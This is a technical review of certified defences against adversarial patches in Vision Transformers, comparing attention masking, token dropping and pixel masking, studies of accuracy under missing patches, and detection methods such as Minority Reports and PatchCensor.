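The two methods differ in cost. With an attention mask, the network still processes all 197 tokens. With n tokens of length d, one layer of ViT-B/16 needs about 12nd² + 2n²d multiplications. The first term covers the learned matrices and the MLP, and the second covers the scores and the weighted sums of values. With d = 768:

| Visible part of the image | Tokens processed | Multiplications per layer | Share of the full cost |
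|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, with an attention mask | 197 | 1.45 billion | 100% |
| All but a 3×3 block of image patches, rest dropped | 188 | 1.38 billion | 95% |
| Two columns of image patches, rest dropped | 29 | 0.21 billion | 14% |

Because d is much larger than n, the first term dominates and the amount of computation is nearly proportional to the number of tokens. Salman and colleagues, who work with views that hide most of the image, confirmed this in timing tests. When only a square 75 pixels wide was visible, dropping the hidden tokens made a ViT-S, a model about a quarter the size of ViT-B, 4.85 times faster. For a defence that hides only a small region, dropping tokens reduces computation by about 5%.

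Masking tokens is more convenient than deleting them when images in the same batch lose different numbers of tokens, because GPUs process sequences of equal length most efficiently. For this reason, Rao and colleagues use masks during training and delete tokens only at inference. Their DeiT-small, which keeps 70% of its tokens at each of three stages, classifies 2,062 images per second instead of 1,338, and its accuracy falls from 79.8% to 79.3%. *MSViT* (2023) combines both methods by moving the active tokens to the front, trimming every sequence to the longest active length in the batch, and masking any inactive tokens that remain. If every mask hides the same number of image patches, all the shortened sequences have equal length, so the defender can delete the tokens instead of masking them.

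A network may add numbers in a different order when tokens are masked than when they are dropped, and rounding can then change the last digits of a class score and, in a near tie, the label. A defender should therefore certify images with the same procedure that the deployed system uses. A network with an attention mask also still computes the masked tokens and multiplies their values by zero. If one of those values overflowed to infinity, the product would be undefined and the error would spread to the visible tokens. Ordinary images are unlikely to cause this, but dropping the tokens prevents it.

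### Leaks between layers

Non-interference fails as soon as one visible token attends to a masked one. Masking only the class token's row is not enough, even though the label comes from the class token, because image patch A can still attend to the corrupted patch C in the first layer, and the class token can then attend to A in the second. In the last layer, only the class token's row affects the label.

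Leaving out the mask in some layers has the same effect, because later masks can't remove information that the visible tokens have already absorbed. *PatchCURE*, by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, describes this problem in a ViT that applies the mask partway through. By then, global attention may have corrupted every token, so masking the token where the corruption started no longer helps. *PatchCURE* addresses this by restricting attention to small groups of tokens in the layers before the mask.

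Methods built for speed often start removing tokens late. In a 12-layer network, Rao and colleagues remove tokens before the fourth, seventh and tenth layers, because identifying uninformative tokens takes some processing. Their claim that masking totally eliminates the effects of dropped tokens is correct for the layers after the removal. But earlier layers have already passed some of the dropped tokens' content to the remaining tokens, so the method gives no guarantee against an adversarial patch. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* calls hiding high-level features late masking and hiding the input regions themselves early masking. For a standard ViT, only early masking gives non-interference.

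Merging tokens can also let hidden content back in. *Accelerating ViT Inference on FPGA through Static and Dynamic Pruning* (2024) removes the tokens that receive the least attention but fuses them into one new token, weighted by how much attention each received. The new token keeps some of their information, which helps accuracy but means the removed patches can still influence the model.

Hierarchical models merge tokens by design. The Swin Transformer starts with 4×4-pixel patches and, between stages, merges each two-by-two group of tokens into one. After three merges, one token represents 32×32 pixels. If an attacker corrupts one token in a group, the merged token contains the attacker's content. The defender then has to mask the merged token, which also discards the three intact ones, or align the mask with the 32-pixel grid from the start.

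A mask can also leak if it uses a finite constant in place of −∞. Suppose a program adds −10 to the masked scores, and the attacker finds pixels that raise the corrupted token's score to 15 above the others. After masking, its score is still 5 higher, which gives it 43% of the attention weight if the other tokens have equal scores.

Overwriting a patch's attention score with a finite constant stops an attacker from changing the score through the patch's key, but the patch's value still contributes to the output. *Masked Transformer for image Anomaly Localization* (2022) tries to reconstruct each image patch from the others and sets the product of the patch's query and key to 0 to stop it from using its own features. Taken literally, this still gives the patch a positive weight on itself, because exp(0) = 1.

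Covert and colleagues describe their mask as "a large negative value", which in practice can give masked patches an attention weight of exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 10⁹ are 64 apart, so adding an ordinary score to −10⁹ leaves it unchanged, and the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero. The largest finite number in a common 16-bit format is 65,504, so programs that use this format need a smaller constant or −∞. A smaller constant is safe if it outweighs any lead in score that the attacker can give a masked patch. Layer normalisation limits the length of every token, so the defender can calculate a limit on the scores from the trained weights.

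### Leaks at the input and output

The proof assumes that visible tokens contain none of the attacker's pixels, so the mask must hide every image patch that the attacked region touches. *Cloak* masks an image patch only if the gripper covers more than half of it. Its image patches are 14×14 pixels, so up to 98 pixels of the gripper can remain in a visible patch. That may be harmless for a gripper, but an attacker could use those pixels to control much of the token's content.

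Rounding up isn't enough if the tokens come from overlapping squares. If the squares are 24 pixels wide but only 16 pixels apart, each extends four pixels beyond its own 16×16 place on every side, so an adversarial patch that fills one such place affects nine tokens instead of one. Networks that run the image through convolutional layers first have the same problem, and every extra layer widens each token's input area. The defender must mask every token whose input area overlaps the attacked region, or cover the region with a constant colour before the first convolution.

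Resizing an image before it enters the network can move attacked pixels across patch borders. Salman and colleagues enlarge the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 to 224×224 by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each pixel into a 7×7 block. They report robustness in terms of the original pixels. A 4×4 adversarial patch becomes a 28×28 square with sharp edges. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, would spread each original pixel over a 13×13 block and the adversarial patch over 34×34 pixels. A mask planned for the 28×28 square could then miss a strip three pixels wide on each side. Shrinking a camera image, or compressing it after the attack, can also blend attacked and clean pixels. The defender should therefore define the attacked region in the original image and work out which image patches it can reach after preprocessing.

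At the other end of the network, the output must not depend on masked tokens. Some ViTs classify an image from the average of all the final tokens instead of a class token, and a plain average would include the corrupted ones. *MSViT* therefore applies its mask to the network's output as well as in every attention layer. Rao and colleagues use a masked average in the part of their network that scores tokens:

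Σᵢ Dᵢuᵢ / Σᵢ Dᵢ

Here uᵢ is the content of token i, and Dᵢ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a removed one. Dividing by the total number of tokens instead would shrink the result, but the attacker still could not influence it, because that number is fixed. In the example's faulty softmax, by contrast, the attacker controls the denominator.

Larger systems often pass all the image tokens on to another network. *Cloak* also applies its mask in this second network, which combines the image with language and the robot's state. Otherwise, that network could use tokens that the image encoder had masked out.

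### Covering the region with a constant colour

Pixel masking needs a much simpler proof. Let r be a map with ones in a region that contains every attacked pixel and zeros elsewhere, and let c be an image of one fixed colour. If x and x' differ only inside the region, then

(1−r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ c = (1−r) ⊙ x' + r ⊙ c

The network receives the same image in both cases, so it gives the same output. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so it also covers convolutional networks, overlapping embeddings, merged tokens and plain averages, and it doesn't require masking attention. Choosing between an attention mask and a constant colour therefore affects accuracy and the amount of computation, but the proof is sound either way.

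In a defence, the fill colour must not depend on the attacked pixels. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* fills hidden image patches with the average colour of the input image, on the grounds that black can be an extreme value for a network that expects normalised pixels. This is reasonable there because the method faces no attacker. In a defence, an attacker who controls a 32×32 square in a 224×224 image could shift the average of each colour channel by up to about 5 of 255 levels, and the fill colour would carry that shift into the network. A colour calculated in advance from the training images avoids both problems.

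A grey square still produces tokens, which have keys and values like any others. If the grey token in the four-token example has exp(s) = 6 and a value of 2, the result is (28 + 6·2)/10 = 4. The attacker can't change this number, but it is well below the 7 that the visible tokens give alone. Similarly, *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) says that a ViT hasn't learned to ignore black patches and treats them as another source of information. Kang and colleagues prefer token dropping because it avoids the bias that a visible mask introduces.

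*LibraGrad* (2024) lists further drawbacks of blackening image patches. A black drawing on a white background hardly changes when the patches that contain it are blackened. A black square can also create artefacts unlike anything in the training images. And the network may use a blank patch's token to store intermediate results, which blackening the patch doesn't prevent. *LibraGrad* therefore removes the tokens and keeps the position embeddings of the rest. These drawbacks matter most when the aim is to explain a prediction. For a defence, the unchanged black drawing isn't a security problem, because blackening a patch still overwrites any pixels an attacker put there.

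One clear advantage of pixel masking is that it doesn't have to follow the patch grid. A 32×32 square that is out of line with the grid both horizontally and vertically touches nine image patches. An attention mask that covers the square must hide all nine, or 48×48 = 2,304 pixels, while a well-placed pixel mask can hide only the square's 1,024 pixels.

Salman and colleagues combine the two methods. They set the hidden pixels to zero, drop the tokens of fully hidden image patches, and keep the tokens of partly hidden ones. If a defender hid the 32×32 square this way, the network would lose one token and keep eight with some blank pixels. The combination is sound because the constant colour replaces the attacker's pixels before the network forms any tokens. In their tests, dropping the tokens of fully hidden patches barely changed accuracy compared with processing them, although they had fine-tuned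 these models on partly hidden images.

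## How accuracy holds up when image patches are missing

Non-interference stops an attacker from influencing a masked prediction, but the prediction is useful only if the network can still recognise the image from the remaining patches. A defender has to remove at most nine of ViT-B/16's 196 image patches, or 4.6% of the picture, to hide a 32×32 adversarial patch. Researchers have usually tested removing far more, often as small squares scattered over the whole image. ViTs kept much of their accuracy in these tests, while standard convolutional networks failed almost completely. Part of this gap came from how the researchers hid the patches.

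### Blacking out half of the image

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested several ViTs, including the DeiT models, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their procedure, PatchDrop, sets the pixels to zero in some of the 196 squares of the patch grid. It therefore masks pixels rather than dropping tokens, despite its name. In the main test, they picked the squares at random and averaged five runs.

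With half of the squares black, DeiT-small classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet50, which has about as many parameters, was correct on 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. With 80% of the squares black, DeiT accuracy was as high as about 60%, and with 90% black, DeiT-B reached 37%. DeiT-B's final features also changed less than ResNet50's. With half of the squares black, their correlation with the features of the intact image was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet50.

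Naseer and colleagues also shrank whole photographs to 128×128 pixels and placed them in a corner of a black 224×224 canvas, so two-thirds of the input was black but no part of the scene was missing. DeiT-small reached 62.9% accuracy and ResNet50 only 5.4%. Shrinking lowers accuracy by itself because objects become smaller and less detailed, but a score as low as ResNet50's suggests that it fails largely because of the black areas, and not only because it lacks information.

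### When the mask determines the label

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the way a region is hidden rather than by the loss of its content. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S with the same basic data augmentation, random crops and flips, and tested both on 10,000 ImageNet images. They blacked out image patches for the ResNet and dropped the tokens for the ViT.

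With a quarter of the image blacked out, the ResNet's labels were already largely unrelated to the picture. With a random half of the patches removed, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The ViT's predictions stayed spread over the classes about as evenly as before, and its errors were milder. In one example, it labelled a flatworm a sea slug, while the ResNet's answers for the same animal included jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling.

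The ResNet changed its predictions quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so lost content can't be the main reason for the changes. Filling the removed patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours instead of black gave similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still contains information from the original pixels, which would let an attacker influence the prediction if a defence used blurring.

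The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, because the tokens for missing patches were dropped from the ViT, while the ResNet received black squares. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested the ViT with black squares. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so the architecture itself makes a considerable difference. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

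ViTs can still have a serious missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when they avoided blacking out the central patches, where a tumour was most likely.

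They corrected the bias without retraining the network. If z is the list of class scores for a masked image, the correction computes

z' = Wz + b

Sridhar and colleagues trained the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected scores for a masked image give the same label the network predicts for the intact image. This reduced the bias about as well as methods that need more computation, and sometimes better. The correction would also be safe in a defence, because a fixed W and b add no information about the hidden pixels. However, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W has a million entries. They warn that a matrix this large can overfit, and suggest making W diagonal in such cases.

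### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

A convolutional network can't simply drop image patches, since its filters slide over a complete grid. In 2023, Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a substitute called layer masking. It works on a trained network without changing the weights:

1. Erase the hidden region. Then fill a strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values, until the strip is as wide as the filter.
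2. Apply the convolution.
3. Mark an output as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and as hidden otherwise.
4. Repeat this for every later layer. At the end, average the features over the visible positions only.

The strip matters because a sharp border between image and zeros activates filters that detect edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi scored each method by the area under its accuracy curve, which is its average accuracy as the share of the image removed rises from 0% to 100%. Across all their tests, layer masking scored 0.560 with the filled strip and 0.450 with zeros.

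The next table gives the scores of ResNet-50 when they removed 16×16 squares in different orders.

| Order of removal | Black squares | Grey squares | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most relevant parts first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least relevant parts first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

With black squares, removing patches at random hurt accuracy more than removing the most relevant parts first, even though random removal leaves more of the object visible early on. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares resemble a maze, while the most relevant parts form one connected area. With layer masking, removing the most relevant parts first hurt accuracy the most, as expected if the harm comes from the lost content.

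With half of the squares removed, layer masking kept ResNet-50 above 70% accuracy. That is about what Naseer and colleagues measured for DeiT-small, and far above the 0.1% they found for a ResNet50 when the squares were blacked out. The visible half evidently contained enough information for a convolutional network too. Even with layer masking, though, the ResNet was less robust than the DeiTs in Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests.

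Layer masking also satisfies non-interference because it erases the hidden pixels before the first convolution. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed it mainly to explain predictions, but they suggest that better masking could help defend against adversarial patches.

Training can also reduce the bias. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 lost far less accuracy when parts of the image were greyed out if its training had used data augmentation that included grey areas. Jain and colleagues also found a large improvement in their ResNet after retraining it with half of the patches blacked out.

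Even after such training, a network can still use the shape of the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid objects behind masks that followed the objects' outlines, then cut the masks into four pieces and swapped the pieces. For classes such as sunglasses, accuracy with black or grey masks depended noticeably on the outline being intact. Training with grey masks reduced the overall loss of accuracy, but it didn't reduce this dependence for such classes. Square masks of a fixed size don't reveal outlines, though the researchers note that a network might associate even a rectangle with a box or a crate.

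### Scattered squares and solid blocks

The effect of removing half of an image depends on which patches are removed. Suppose a bird fills a 3×3 block of patches in a 14×14 grid. If a defender removes a random half of the 196 patches, all nine of the bird's patches disappear in only about 0.2% of cases. If the defender removes the left half of the image instead, the whole bird disappears in 5 of its 12 possible horizontal positions, or 42%. A 3×3 mask removes only nine patches, but it hides the entire bird in one of the mask's 144 possible positions.

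Naseer and colleagues varied the size of the black squares and found that with large ones, 56 pixels wide, the ViTs' advantage over ResNet-50 shrank considerably when much of the image was black. They suggest that removal on this scale often leaves nothing that any network could use to recognise the object. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50's missingness bias was weaker for very large squares, so the gap may also have narrowed because the black pattern misled ResNet-50 less. The 56-pixel test removed several squares at random positions rather than one solid block.

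The ViTs also did better when the size of the black squares was a multiple of the model's patch size, for example 32 pixels. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the squares off the patch grid, most models behaved much as before, but the accuracy of ViT-L, which has over 300 million parameters, dropped noticeably. A defender who uses pixel masking to avoid hiding whole image patches may therefore lose accuracy with some models.

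Jain and colleagues also ran a test closer to removing a single region. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S to list the objects in photographs, then hid the people in 21,634 images, leaving visible any part that overlapped the box around another object. The ViT, with the tokens for those areas dropped, gave more consistent answers about the remaining objects than the ResNet did with the areas blacked out. This suggests that the advantage of ViTs extends to connected regions, at least when the hidden region isn't the object in question.

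### Object and background

Naseer and colleagues separated objects from background by using the attention of DINO, a ViT trained without labels, to estimate how much each patch contributes to the object. They then removed patches, starting with either the most or the least relevant, until a chosen share of this object information was gone. That share doesn't correspond to the share of the image removed. Half of the object information may lie in a tenth of the pixels, so removing the other half can black out nine-tenths of the picture.

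DeiT-B's accuracy was 81.7% on intact images and 75.5% when a random half of the squares were blacked out. It was 68.1% and 71.3% in the two tests that removed half of the object information. Hiding a small area over the object can therefore reduce accuracy more than hiding half of the image at random. A defence that masks every possible position will cover the object, so average accuracy over random masks overestimates how well the defence works.

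Accuracy can depend heavily on which patches are missing. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and scored each image patch by how similar its final token was to the class token. The highest-scoring patches were mostly in the background rather than on the object. The researchers then hid patches in the input image and classified it again. Hiding up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest scores, didn't reduce accuracy and in some cases raised it by 1.2%. Hiding 70% starting with the lowest scores cut accuracy by up to 60%.

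Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens during processing. When they hide the background in the input, the network still recognises the object from the patches that show it. This test favours masking, because the scores that help to locate the object come from a first pass over the complete image. In a defence, an attacker could influence that pass. The test also masks pixels instead of dropping tokens, so it doesn't measure accuracy under exact removal.

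### Possible reasons for the robustness of ViTs

One explanation is that images are redundant. Neighbouring patches often show the same fur, sky or wall, and an object usually has several recognisable parts. The tests with larger squares support this. So does the fact that layer masking works, which shows that half of an image is often enough for a ResNet too. But redundancy can't explain why black squares reduce a ViT's accuracy so much less than a ResNet's, since both networks receive the same visible content.

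Naseer and colleagues tested how much ViTs depend on layout by shuffling the image patches. The DeiTs kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks, and a ViT without position embeddings still performed reasonably well. The researchers therefore reject the idea that position embeddings explain some of the difference by helping the network fit the remaining patches into a complete scene. Their evidence is indirect because a shuffled image still contains all its patches. A more direct test would remove patches from models with and without position embeddings and compare how much accuracy each loses.

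Naseer and colleagues instead credit attention, which can adapt to whatever is visible. In DeiT-B, the early layers attended to all areas of a partly black image, while the later layers concentrated on the visible ones. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed the attention without changing it. The Swin Transformer was also more robust than ResNet50, although it limits attention to small windows and has no class token, so the effect doesn't require attention across the whole image in every layer.

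Cutting connections between tokens tests more directly how much attention a ViT needs. *Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation* (2026) reports that performance fell by only 7% in classification when 75% of the attention connections were missing, and by 2% in matching images with text. Keeping only connections between nearby tokens preserved performance 7.6 times better than keeping only random ones, which suggests that distant connections matter less.

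However, these experiments kept every image patch in the input, and a patch's content can still reach tokens it isn't connected to through other tokens. The figures therefore don't measure how well a network performs when image content is missing.

### Training with missing patches

Differences in training complicate the comparison between DeiT-small's 70% and ResNet50's 0.1%. The DeiTs had heavy data augmentation, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that augmentation makes both ResNets and ViTs more robust to missing regions. *TdAttenMix* (2025) compared two DeiT-small models with different augmentation. The one trained on mixtures of images was more accurate at every level of PatchDrop, whether the black squares were placed at random, on the object or on the background. Jain and colleagues gave both networks the same augmentation, so their results are better evidence for an effect of architecture.

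Some networks are trained on incomplete images throughout training. A masked autoencoder (MAE), for example, hides most of an image's patches, processes the visible ones with a ViT and learns to reconstruct the rest. This might make such a network especially good at classifying images with missing patches.

Jain and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea by retraining their ViT-S with a random half of the tokens dropped from every image. Its predictions under token dropping changed about as often as the original model's, whereas the same kind of retraining had greatly helped the ResNet. So training with missing tokens isn't the main source of robustness for a ViT of this size under moderate removal. A defender can still fine-tune a network on the exact masks the defence will use, as Huang and colleagues did for PatchCensor.

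*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found a similar result for moderate removal. It compared versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. When more than 20% of the image was missing, a CLIP trained with masking was only about 0.7% more accurate than the standard CLIP, which was trained without it. A third model, DREAM, was trained both with masking and to generate images. When more than 80% of the image was missing, DREAM was over 6.2 times as accurate as the standard CLIP. It also did better than the masked CLIP at every level of removal, so its advantage doesn't come from masking alone.

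Studies of how pretraining affects robustness have mixed results. In their colonoscopy experiments, Kang and colleagues had to remove more tokens to change the prediction of an MAE-pretrained ViT-B/16 than to change those of the supervised and DINO models. But a ViT-B/16 with no pretraining was also more robust than those two, and its robustness can't come from reconstructing images. These experiments always removed the most influential token and had only two classes, so they don't predict accuracy on ImageNet under a fixed mask.

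*PoseBench* (2026) tested newer pretrained models, including DINOv2, on recognising the pose of partly hidden objects. DINOv2 lost the least performance as more of the object's surface was hidden. Ordinary supervised ViTs and BEiT lost the most, even though BEiT, like MAE, learns by predicting the content of hidden patches. DeiT III barely declined, but *PoseBench* attributes this to its poor performance even on fully visible objects. Recognising a pose is a different task from naming an object, but BEiT's result is a reason not to assume that masked pretraining makes a ViT robust to missing patches.

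Training details can also matter when the architecture and objective stay the same. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained ViTs on ImageNet with the MAE or DINOv3 objective, either at full depth from the start or by starting with four layers and copying layers until the network reached its final size. With MAE, growing the network made classification more robust to masking of both random patches and meaningful regions. With DINOv3, one form of growth helped when meaningful regions were missing. *CODI* (2026), another method for training ViTs without labels, improved accuracy when either random patches or the patches that attracted the most attention were missing. Its advantage grew as more random patches were removed.

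Some ways of adapting a pretrained model can reduce its robustness. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) hid parts of vehicles behind artificial obstructions such as grids, rain and snow. With scattered obstructions, the models began to confuse vehicle and background when only 20% was covered. Training a new classifier on top of the unchanged network was markedly less robust than using CLIP directly, partly because the robustness measure scales with accuracy on unobstructed images. Fine-tuning the whole network recovered part of the loss. A defender who adapts a pretrained ViT should therefore measure masked accuracy on the adapted model instead of relying on figures for the original.

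## Detecting an adversarial patch by masking every possible position

A mask stops an adversarial patch from affecting the prediction only if it covers the whole patch, and the defender doesn't know where the patch is. The defender can instead mask every possible position in turn and compare the labels. Suppose that hiding any one region of an unattacked image leaves its label unchanged. If an attacker later alters one region, masking that region still produces the original label, so a wrong label will disagree with at least one masked prediction. Huang and colleagues applied this principle in PatchCensor, which uses attention masks in a ViT. They first posted the method in 2021 as PatchVeto and published it in 2023. By then, convolutional networks already had a similar defence that covers pixels.

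### Minority Reports

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park et al., 2020) slides a square across the image, hiding the pixels beneath it, and classifies the image at every step. On MNIST, a dataset of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, it uses a 7×7 square to defend against a 5×5 adversarial patch. Moving the square one pixel at a time gives 22 by 22 positions, or 484 predictions. Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it can usually hide the whole patch at three horizontal and three vertical positions, so the grid of predictions contains a 3×3 block that the attacker can't influence.

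In the simplest version, each 3×3 block of neighbouring predictions votes for a label if all nine agree on it, and otherwise abstains. The system returns a class if all the votes are for it, and raises an alarm if more than one class receives votes. The defence certifies an image when every block votes for the correct class. If a certified image is then attacked, at least one block still votes for the correct class, so a vote for any other class triggers the alarm.

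This argument, as the paper describes it, has a gap at the edges of the image. The square never extends past the border, so only one of its positions, instead of nine, hides an adversarial patch in the corner. Letting the square extend two pixels past the border on each side would close the gap, with 26 by 26 positions instead of 22 by 22.

The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold. A block votes for a class if the network's average confidence in it, leaving out the lowest of the nine values, is high enough. One stray prediction then can't silence a block. The proof still works, because the attacker can't change any of the nine values in an unaffected block. McCoyd and colleagues report three settings on CIFAR-10, and they count a false alarm as an error:

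| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Medium | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| High | 92.4% | 43.8% |

With a low threshold, fewer blocks abstain, so the defence can certify more images. But more blocks also vote for a wrong class, which causes false alarms. Without the defence, the network classified 92.5% of intact images correctly.

McCoyd and colleagues trained their networks on images with a randomly placed square hidden, and gave them an extra input that marks the hidden pixels. Without this training, the defence hardly worked, as one would expect from the missingness bias of convolutional networks.

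One-pixel steps are also impractical for larger images. Against a 32×32 adversarial patch in a 224×224 image, a 34×34 square has 191² = 36,481 positions. McCoyd and colleagues suggest larger steps, but the square must then be larger to keep nine predictions unaffected. Its side must be p + 3s pixels, where p is the side of the adversarial patch and s is the step. With 16-pixel steps, the square is 80 pixels wide and hides 12.8% of the image at each position.

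### Sliding an attention mask over the tokens

PatchCensor moves its mask in steps of one token and relies on a single unaffected prediction instead of nine. For an image x, it works as follows:

1. Classify x without a mask. The result is the label f(x).
2. Mask a square block of tokens in every layer and classify x again. Repeat this for every position of the block in the token grid. The results are the masked predictions f₁(x) to fₖ(x).
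3. If all k masked predictions equal f(x), return f(x) as verified. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

None of these steps requires the correct label, so the system can run them on any image. A labelled test image counts towards certified accuracy if the system's prediction is both verified and correct.

The mask must be large enough for the worst alignment with the patch grid. Let w be the width of the adversarial patch and P the width of an image patch. The adversarial patch touches the most columns when only its first column of pixels lies in one image patch and the other w − 1 extend into the next ones. It then touches ⌈(w − 1)/P⌉ + 1 columns, where the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues use a slightly simpler bound for the width of the mask in tokens:

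N = ⌈w/P⌉ + 1

The two formulas differ only when w is one more than a multiple of P. For example, a 17-pixel square touches at most two columns of 16-pixel image patches, but the simpler formula gives three. A mask of N by N tokens therefore covers any square up to (N − 1)P + 1 pixels wide.

If the grid has G image patches per side, the mask can start in any of the first G − N + 1 columns and as many rows, so the number of positions is

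k = (G − N + 1)²

These k masks form a covering mask set, meaning that any allowed adversarial patch lies wholly inside at least one of them. ViT-B/16 has G = 14 at an input size of 224 pixels, which gives:

| Side of the adversarial patch | Share of the image | Mask in tokens | Share of the image hidden | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 2×2 | 2.0% | 169 |
| 32 | 2.0% | 3×3 | 4.6% | 144 |
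| 48 | 4.6% | 4×4 | 8.2% | 121 |
| 112 | 25% | 8×8 | 33% | 49 |

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a much smaller grid. A 30×30 image has nine image patches of 10×10 pixels, and the adversarial patch is 5×5 pixels. It can touch at most 2×2 image patches, so the mask is 2×2 and has four positions. With the image patches numbered 1 to 9, row by row, mask A hides patches 1, 2, 4 and 5, mask B hides 2, 3, 5 and 6, mask C hides 4, 5, 7 and 8, and mask D hides 5, 6, 8 and 9.

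Suppose the image shows a cat and the adversarial patch lies across the border between patches 2 and 3. Only mask B covers it completely. The labels below are invented, and show what the attacker might achieve:

| | No mask | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | "cat", verified |
| Attack changes every label it can reach | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog | alarm |
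| Attack changes only the unmasked label | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | alarm |
| Attack changes one masked label | cat | cat | cat | dog | cat | alarm |
| Attack changes no label | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | "cat", verified |

In the fourth case the returned label is correct, but the alarm still sounds. The system does not verify "dog" in any of the cases, because mask B always gives "cat".

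### Why a wrong label cannot pass

Suppose an image x has correct label y, and the model predicts y for x both without a mask and under every mask. Let x' be any attacked version of x in A(x).

1. The masks form a covering mask set, so some mask j hides every image patch that the adversarial patch touches.
2. By non-interference, the prediction with mask j is the same for both images, so fⱼ(x') = fⱼ(x) = y.
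3. Suppose the system verifies the label of x'. Then all its predictions agree, and in particular f(x') = fⱼ(x').
4. Together these give f(x') = y, so the verified label is correct. If the attack has changed the label, the predictions can't all agree, and the system raises an alarm.

The defender doesn't need to know which mask is j, but without knowing this, PatchCensor can't ignore even one prediction that differs from the others. A 32-pixel square that touches a full 3×3 block of image patches lies inside exactly one of the 144 masks, so the prediction that differs may be the only one the attacker couldn't influence. Minority Reports can tolerate an outlier because it has nine predictions that the attacker couldn't influence, but at the same step size it has to mask a larger area to get them.

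The proof also requires every masked prediction to be correct on the clean image. If one mask produces a wrong label, an attacker who places the patch where that mask covers it may be able to make all the other predictions match that label.

### Results on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested a pretrained ViT-B/16 with a clean accuracy of 81.8%. Without any fine-tuning, it gave these results on ImageNet:

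| Adversarial patch | Certified accuracy | Labels verified | Alarms on clean images | Accuracy of verified labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the pixels | 72.0% | 80.3% | 19.7% | 89.7% |
| 2.0% | 67.2% | 73.5% | 26.5% | 91.4% |
| 4.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% | 33.0% | 92.4% |
| 8.2% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 39.6% | 93.3% |
| 12.8% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 94.0% |
| 18.4% | 44.1% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 94.6% |
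| 25.0% | 37.1% | 39.1% | 60.9% | 94.8% |

Even when every mask hides a third of the image, all 50 predictions are correct for 37.1% of the images. The same network produced every result in the column, because a different adversarial patch size requires changing only the masks, whereas Minority Reports trains its network for one patch size.

The paper gives three different figures for the 2% adversarial patch. The abstract's 67.1% differs from the figure in the table above, apparently only because of rounding. The main comparison with other defences lists 69.4%, which matches a separate run with fine-tuning. It pairs that figure with a clean accuracy of 81.8% from the network without fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned network reached 82.7%. The figure for PatchCensor without extra training is therefore about 67%.

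McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of the images their defence couldn't certify were safe in practice. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tested this for PatchCensor's rule by attacking images on which at least one masked prediction was wrong. On almost all of these images from ImageNet, they could use a 32-pixel adversarial patch to make the masked predictions agree on a wrong label, which raised no alarm. On traffic signs, they succeeded for more than a quarter of the images they attacked. Certified accuracy on ImageNet therefore seems to be close to the test's true robustness.

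### Alarms on unattacked images

None of the images in the table above contained an adversarial patch, so every alarm on them is false. At 2%, more than one image in four triggers a false alarm. One reason is that a single disagreement among the 144 masked predictions is enough to trigger one. If each prediction had an independent 0.2% chance of disagreeing, 25% of images would trigger an alarm. Real disagreements aren't independent, because neighbouring masks hide nearly the same content, but the calculation shows how quickly rare errors add up.

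However, many of these alarms fall on images that the network misclassifies anyway. The figures for the 2% adversarial patch divide the test images as follows:

| | Verified | Alarm | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 67.2% | 14.6% | 81.8% |
| Label wrong | 6.3% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| All images | 73.5% | 26.5% | 100% |

The alarm sounds on 18% of the correctly labelled images and on 65% of the mislabelled ones. A user who discards every image with an alarm therefore gets more accurate labels, but fewer of them. Huang and colleagues compare the method to classifiers that can withhold a prediction, and suggest it for systems with a fallback.

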